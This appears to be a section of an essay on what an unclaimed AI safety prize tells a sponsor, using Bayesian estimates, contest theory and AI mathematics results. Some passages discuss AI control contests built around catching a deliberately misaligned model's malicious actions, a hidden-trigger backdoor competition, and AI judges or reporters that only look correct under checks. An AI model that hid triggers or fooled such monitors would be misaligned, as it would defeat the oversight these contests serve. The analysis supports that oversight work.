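### How far one failure should move a sponsor

Suppose that before opening a prize, the sponsor thinks there is a chance *p* that people could solve the problem by the deadline if enough of them worked on it. (In the entry condition for lunar teams, *p* was instead one team's chance of winning.) Let *E* be the entrants' serious effort in person-years, and *r* the rate of solutions per person-year if the problem is solvable. If a solvable problem takes 50 person-years on average, *r* is 0.02.

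Now divide the effort into many small pieces. If the problem is solvable, each piece has a small chance of success, and the chance that they all fail is exp(−*rE*), where exp is the exponential function. If the problem isn't solvable, they all fail for certain. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the problem was solvable, once the prize has ended without a winner, is:

*p* × exp(−*rE*) ÷ (*p* × exp(−*rE*) + 1 − *p*)

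Starting from *p* = 0.6, the answer depends heavily on how much effort the prize drew:

| *rE* | Chance of a winner if the problem is solvable | Chance it was solvable, after no winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 48% |
| 2 | 86% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

After a prize that people ignored, the sponsor should believe almost exactly what it believed before.

Most AI safety prizes probably belong near the top of this table. If each of the 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) took a week, together they took about four person-years. If a full solution would take 50 person-years on average, *rE* is 0.08, and the lack of a solution should lower a 60% chance only to 58%. Even this overstates the drop, because overlapping proposals add little to *E*.

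The sponsor also has to guess *r*, and nobody has much idea what it is for alignment problems. Suppose the sponsor thinks *rE* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.9, which averages to 2. The chance that the problem was solvable is then 41% after a failure, compared with 17% if *rE* were known to be 2, because the problem may have been solvable but much harder than expected.

One way to measure *r* is to set problems that have been solved but not published. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, giving AI systems a week to solve ten problems from their own research. OpenAI's chief scientist said that an unreleased model had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Since all ten were solvable, the failures are evidence only about the model. A success rate of one half corresponds to an *rE* of about 0.7.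 If the same model then failed under the same conditions on an unsolved problem that looked about as hard, a sponsor who had thought the problem 60% likely to be solvable should lower that estimate to 43%.

### When the judges may have missed a solution

So far the formula assumes that the judges pay for any real solution. Let *f* be the chance of a false rejection. A solvable problem can then go unpaid because nobody solved it or because somebody did and got nothing:

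*chance of no payment if solvable* = exp(−*rE*) + *f* × (1 − exp(−*rE*))

With *rE* = 2 and *f* = 0.5, the chance that a solvable problem's prize goes unpaid is 57%, compared with 14% under perfect judging. After an unpaid prize, the chance that the problem was solvable is therefore 46% rather than 17%. Even unlimited effort *E* would lower the 46% only to 43%, because half of all prizes for solvable problems would still go unpaid.

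In the same example, there is a 35% chance that a real solution is among the rejected entries. A sponsor that distrusts its judging should therefore reread those entries before spending anything on a second round.

These figures assume that the judges would make the same mistake about every solution, as happens when the criterion itself is wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated and teams kept submitting new solutions, the judges would eventually accept one, and the answer would be 36% instead of 46%. A sponsor would benefit from finding out which kind of mistake is more likely, because a second panel can correct careless judging but will repeat errors caused by a bad criterion.

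### How entrants lose heart

Entrants can also infer that a problem may not be solvable, which affects how hard they try. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a contest in which nobody knows at the start whether the goal is feasible. In the simplest version, the first team to succeed takes the whole prize and everyone hears about it immediately. The longer they go without hearing of a success, the less hopeful all the teams become, following the formula above.

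A team carries on while the expected gain from a little more work covers its cost. If a person-year costs *k* and the prize is *P*, teams stop when their belief that the problem is solvable falls to:

*stopping belief* = *k* ÷ (*r* × *P*)

If a person-year costs $200,000 and *r* is again 0.02, teams competing for a $20 million prize give up when they think the problem is 50% likely to be solvable. Starting from 60%, they reach that point after about 20 person-years. With a $100 million prize, they continue until their estimate falls to 10%, after about 130 person-years, and with a $15 million prize, nobody enters.

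In this model, a small prize can't provide strong evidence that a hard problem is insoluble, however long the sponsor leaves it open. Teams abandon the $20 million prize when the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 50%, because continuing is then no longer worth the money. An observer who sees that every team has quit should therefore still put the chance at 50%.

Extending the deadline achieves nothing once every team has given up. To get them working again, the sponsor has to offer more money, reduce the teams' costs or wait for better tools. Better tools raise *r*, and doubling *r* lowers the stopping belief exactly as much as doubling the prize does.

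Halac and colleagues find that extra teams don't raise the chance of success in this version of the contest. Ten teams become discouraged sooner than five, after doing the same total amount of work. Counting entrants is therefore a poor way to measure how thoroughly people have explored a problem. But the result depends on all the teams learning about the same possibility. If their approaches are unrelated, one team's failure need not discourage the others.

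### What the sponsor announces during the contest

A sponsor can also influence effort by deciding when to announce a success. In a made-up example, two teams compete for $10 million over two years. The problem has a 60% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each team has a 50% chance of solving it in each year it spends working. A year's work costs a team $1.2 million. Both teams work in the first year. One fails and has to decide whether to continue.

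| What the second year's work is worth to that team | Sponsor announces a success at once | Sponsor announces nothing until the end |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes everything | $1.02m if the rival also failed | $0.80m |
| Successful teams share equally | $1.02m if the rival also failed | $1.34m |

If the sponsor announces successes and hasn't announced one, the team knows that its rival failed too. It then thinks the problem is only 27% likely to be solvable, so another year isn't worth $1.2 million. If the sponsor keeps successes secret, the team knows only that it has failed itself, and its estimate is 43%. But the rival may already have won, and under a winner-take-all rule a second solution would earn nothing. Secrecy alone therefore makes the team even less willing to continue.

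Combining secrecy with sharing the prize works better. The rival's success would halve the team's prize, but it would also mean the problem was solvable. The second year is therefore worth more than it costs, so the team stays.

This advice would be awkward to follow in AI safety. A sponsor that received a working alignment method in the second month would want developers to use it immediately, and couldn't responsibly hide it to keep the other teams motivated. Many AI safety researchers also care about the problem for its own sake and will keep working on it long after the prize stops justifying the effort. The model is more relevant to a company that could work on something else.

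### When a paid prize is wrong

Halac and colleagues assume the sponsor can tell when a team has succeeded. Judges of alignment proposals often can't, so they may award the prize for something that doesn't work.

In the example of the $20 million prize, there is a 20% chance that anyone finds a real solution before the teams give up. Suppose the judges would recognise a real solution half the time and, if there isn't one, have a 10% chance of being fooled by a wrong one. If the sponsor pays, there is then only a 56% chance that the solution is real. More wrong entries lower that chance. If 100 teams send in wrong solutions, and each has a 1% chance of fooling the judges, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A paid prize is then about five times as likely to be a mistake as a success.

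Even experts in an exact subject sometimes mistake a wrong answer for a right one. OpenAI first thought its model had solved six of the First Proof problems, then withdrew its claim to one of them. It had warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In alignment, the wrong answers may look best. The two reporters in the ELK problem give identical answers to every question that people can check, so a panel that tests only those questions will pay for either. Paying for a false solution could also do more harm than withholding a reward. When the Commissioners of Longitude withheld half of one clockmaker's reward, they annoyed him and delayed his money, but an AI developer that relied on a false solution might deploy a system it couldn't control.

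### Delaney's case for hardware prizes

Delaney thinks sponsors should start with problems where they can say precisely what they want. In a July 2026 post, he picks compute verification (ways of checking what the chips in a data centre are doing) as the most promising area. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, or promise to buy a certain number of devices.

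A verification device's cost and speed are easy to measure, but the device also has to work when its owner is trying to defeat it. The sponsor can hire people to attack it. If they fail, the formula applies to them too, so ten weak attackers finding nothing is poor evidence that the device is secure. A sensible hardware prize would probably need a second prize for breaking the winning entry.

Delaney places AI control somewhere between hardware and alignment. Control research tries to limit the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. Entrants might have to use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches malicious actions by a stronger model, which researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The sponsor would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget. This gives a clear score, but a supervisor that works on a deliberately misaligned model may miss malicious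 actions by a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

He doubts that anyone can write a detailed criterion for alignment itself. He considers a grand prize, perhaps billions of dollars, that a sponsor would pay only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved the problem. But he expects many incremental improvements along the way and doesn't think one big prize at the end is the best approach.

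An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence if the panel is very demanding. Such a panel would seldom pay for a false solution, but it would also turn down many real ones. Suppose it rejected nine real solutions in ten, and the sponsor initially saw a 60% chance that the problem was solvable. By the formula, that chance could not fall below 57%, however much effort went into winning the prize. Even decades without a winner could provide almost no information about whether the problem was solvable.

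One reader, Austin, replied that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, making it easy for them to take part and giving them quick feedback. He said a large prize mattered less, and he was unimpressed by some of Open Philanthropy's well-paid contests. He preferred an annual award for the best AI safety work, a kind of Nobel prize for the field, whose main reward would be prestige. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help establish prestige.

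Austin is right to emphasise recruitment, because a sponsor that persuades five strong teams to enter also learns more if the prize goes unclaimed. An annual award may well be better value, but a sponsor can't use it to find out whether a particular problem can be solved yet.

### Four thousand recorded attempts

AI systems can now supply effort that a prize would otherwise have to attract. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

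The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, computing equal to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost about as much as successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than XPRIZE awarded in its wildfire competition.

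A sponsor would learn much more from a record like this than from an unclaimed prize. It would know that somebody had tried each problem, and roughly how hard, because an AI lab can assign the work instead of having to attract entrants. It could also give the same problems to the next model and see which ones could now be solved.

A sponsor needs to know how many attempts were made. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solved problems, but Willison (2026) noticed that it gave no figure for how many others the company had tried without success, so readers couldn't tell ten solutions in ten attempts from ten in a thousand. AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI labs in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to publish the prompts, time and cost for every result. When a lab releases many results at once,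 the group also wants to know how the lab chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI consulted the group and published a count, although Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

A success rate applies only to the list of problems used to measure it. OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and the fall to 9% presumably reflects a different selection of problems, since the model is unlikely to have become worse.

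Each of the 3,600 or so failures is still fairly weak evidence. If the model could have made progress on 30% of the 4,000 problems given many attempts at each, then a single attempt was enough for about a third of those. After one failed attempt at a problem, the chance that the model could make progress on it with more attempts should fall from 30% to 23%. That drop is real but too small to justify abandoning the problem.

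Longer attempts have succeeded on harder problems. The most striking result in the October release was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI said had not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A record of a failed attempt needs to state the date, model and budget, or readers will soon give the failure too much weight.

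### Why this works less well without a proof checker

OpenAI's model could try thousands of problems with little effort because mathematicians have Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Even a very capable model's proofs need checking, and OpenAI soon withdrew three and had to repair 14 others.

An AI model could also write 4,000 proposals for solving an alignment problem, but an expert who spent two hours judging each one would need four years to finish. Each proposal would also be another chance to approve something wrong. Asking for more entries would then increase *E* by less than it increased the risk of a false success, especially if all the entries came from copies of one model with the same blind spots.

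The AI judges that Delaney hopes for would save a lot of time on routine checks. But an AI judge trained to agree with human experts may learn to approve whatever convinces them, which is close to the fault the ELK prize was meant to prevent.

Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the statement in Lean expresses the problem people care about. This was easy for the partial Riemann result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Nobody knows how to write a similarly short formal statement that means "this AI system does what people intend".

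Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, makes a similar point about the model itself. He writes that it might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He also complains that nothing was known about the failure rate, but the figure of 4,000 largely fills that gap. His doubt about generality is reasonable. A sponsor that wants to know whether AI can solve alignment problems should test it on alignment problems, because its record in number theory is only weak evidence.

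Cheap AI entrants should still make some unclaimed prizes more informative. If an attempt costs $1,000, a one-in-fifty chance of winning $50,000 is enough to justify it. So when a prize has an automatic test and anyone can use a capable model, the cost of entering becomes a less plausible explanation for a lack of winners. This would apply to Delaney's control contest, but hardly to a prize that a panel awards for the best argument.

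### Why unclaimed does not mean safe or impossible

Some AI safety prizes reward people for finding faults. If nobody claims one, that is weak evidence that the system has no serious faults, unless people searched hard and the judges were reliable. The same formula applies, with *p* as the chance that a serious fault exists and *r* as the rate at which people find it. If *rE* is 0.1, a 60% chance of a fault falls only to 58%. Lowering it to 1% takes an *rE* of 5, which is fifty times as much effort, and nearly perfect judging. If there is a 2% chance that the judges would dismiss a real fault, no amount of searching can reduce the 60% below about 3%.

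Anyone who took the Inverse Scaling Prize's unclaimed $100,000 grand prize as a sign that larger models were safe would have missed prompt injection, the subject of an entry that won only a small award.

Some faults are almost impossible to find by searching. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to find a trigger that the organisers had hidden in an AI model. If nobody had found it, the organisers would still have known it was there, but outsiders testing the model might have concluded that the model was harmless.

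Other sponsors could plant faults to measure how good their searchers are. If a sponsor hides ten triggers and entrants find four, *rE* is about 0.5 for faults of that kind, so the chance that an unplanted one exists should fall from 60% to about 47%. The real fault may be harder to find than the planted ones, in which case the chance would be higher than 47%.

The word "impossible" is just as misleading, because "solvable" in the formula means solvable by people like these entrants before the deadline. When the chance that a problem is solvable falls to 17%, the other 83% includes both problems that nobody can ever solve and problems that will be easy in three years. A sponsor can't distinguish between them based on effort alone. Mathematicians sometimes can distinguish them by proving that a conjecture is false, and 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. A sponsor of an alignment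 prize could similarly offer an award to anyone who showed that the goal was unreachable as written.

Either mistake could affect decisions outside the contest. A company might cite an unclaimed prize for finding faults as evidence that its model is ready to release. It might cite an unclaimed prize for a safeguard as evidence that no better safeguard exists and that it can't reasonably be expected to wait for one. A regulator shouldn't accept either argument until the company has shown who tried to win the prize, for how long and with what access to the model.

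### What to record while the prize is open

To estimate *E*, a sponsor needs to know how many people made a serious attempt and how many hours they worked. It should ask teams for these figures when they submit an entry and when they leave, since few will remember them accurately a year later. Teams should list AI work separately, with the model, the number of attempts and the cost, because a thousand runs of one model aren't equivalent to a thousand researchers.

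Reports of near misses should include the step at which each entry failed. In a contest like ELK, this could be the counterexample that defeated each proposal. Entrants will be reluctant to publish work that a rival might use, so Delaney suggests paying intermediate prizes for promising failures and partial results if the teams share them.

A team's departure from the competition is evidence about the problem if the team tried its best idea and saw why it can't work, but not if it left because it found customers or its main researcher took another job. Teams may give whichever reason sounds better, so it helps to ask several members privately.

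Finally, the sponsor needs to estimate how often its judges are wrong. It can ask a second panel to judge a sample of the entries without seeing the first panel's decisions. If somebody has solved a simpler version of the problem, it can also slip in a few entries whose quality it already knows.

| What the record shows | Probable explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Few serious hours, and capable people never entered | The offer was too small, too risky or too little known | Rewrite the offer, or hire somebody |
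| Many hours, and the best entries were still improving at the deadline | Teams needed more time | Renew |
| Good entries that failed on a minor rule, or judges who disagreed | False rejection | Judge the entries again, then rewrite the criterion |
| Most teams completed some steps and got stuck on the same one | One part is much harder than the rest | Split the prize and fund work on the hard part |
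| Many hours on different approaches, little progress, and teams that left without hope | The goal is out of reach for now | Close, and publish the failures |
| Somebody outside the contest has reached the goal | The prize is no longer necessary | Close |

The prize that drew the least effort can be the best one to relaunch. In the two cases from the start of this section, the problem has a 58% chance of being solvable after the ignored prize. If a better offer raises *rE* to 2 in the second round, the chance of a winner is 50%, compared with just 5% if the sponsor repeats the prize without improving it. After the prize that people seriously attempted, a second round with an *rE* of 2 has only a 15% chance of producing a winner, unless something has changed since the first round.

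A sponsor can rewrite a prize without increasing the award. MIRI's visible thoughts project lacked a manager, and paying a salary for one might have achieved more than a larger award. Renewing a prize makes most sense when the sponsor can point to a trend, such as scores that rose each round or a new model that does part of the task.

A sponsor should split a prize only if the parts are useful separately or if it can check that they will fit together. In a control contest, it might pay separately for detecting malicious actions and for stopping them without interrupting ordinary work. In a theoretical problem like ELK, researchers whose method handles eight of nine counterexamples may have to start again to handle the ninth, so paying for the first eight could encourage people to keep refining a method that can't solve the whole problem.

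Closing an unclaimed prize is the hardest choice to justify to outsiders, because they see no winner whether researchers tried the problem thoroughly or neglected it. When the sponsor closes the prize, it should publish the hours spent on the problem, the approaches that failed and its estimate of the judges' error rate. It should also say what would make it reopen the prize, such as a model that passes a test that every earlier model failed.
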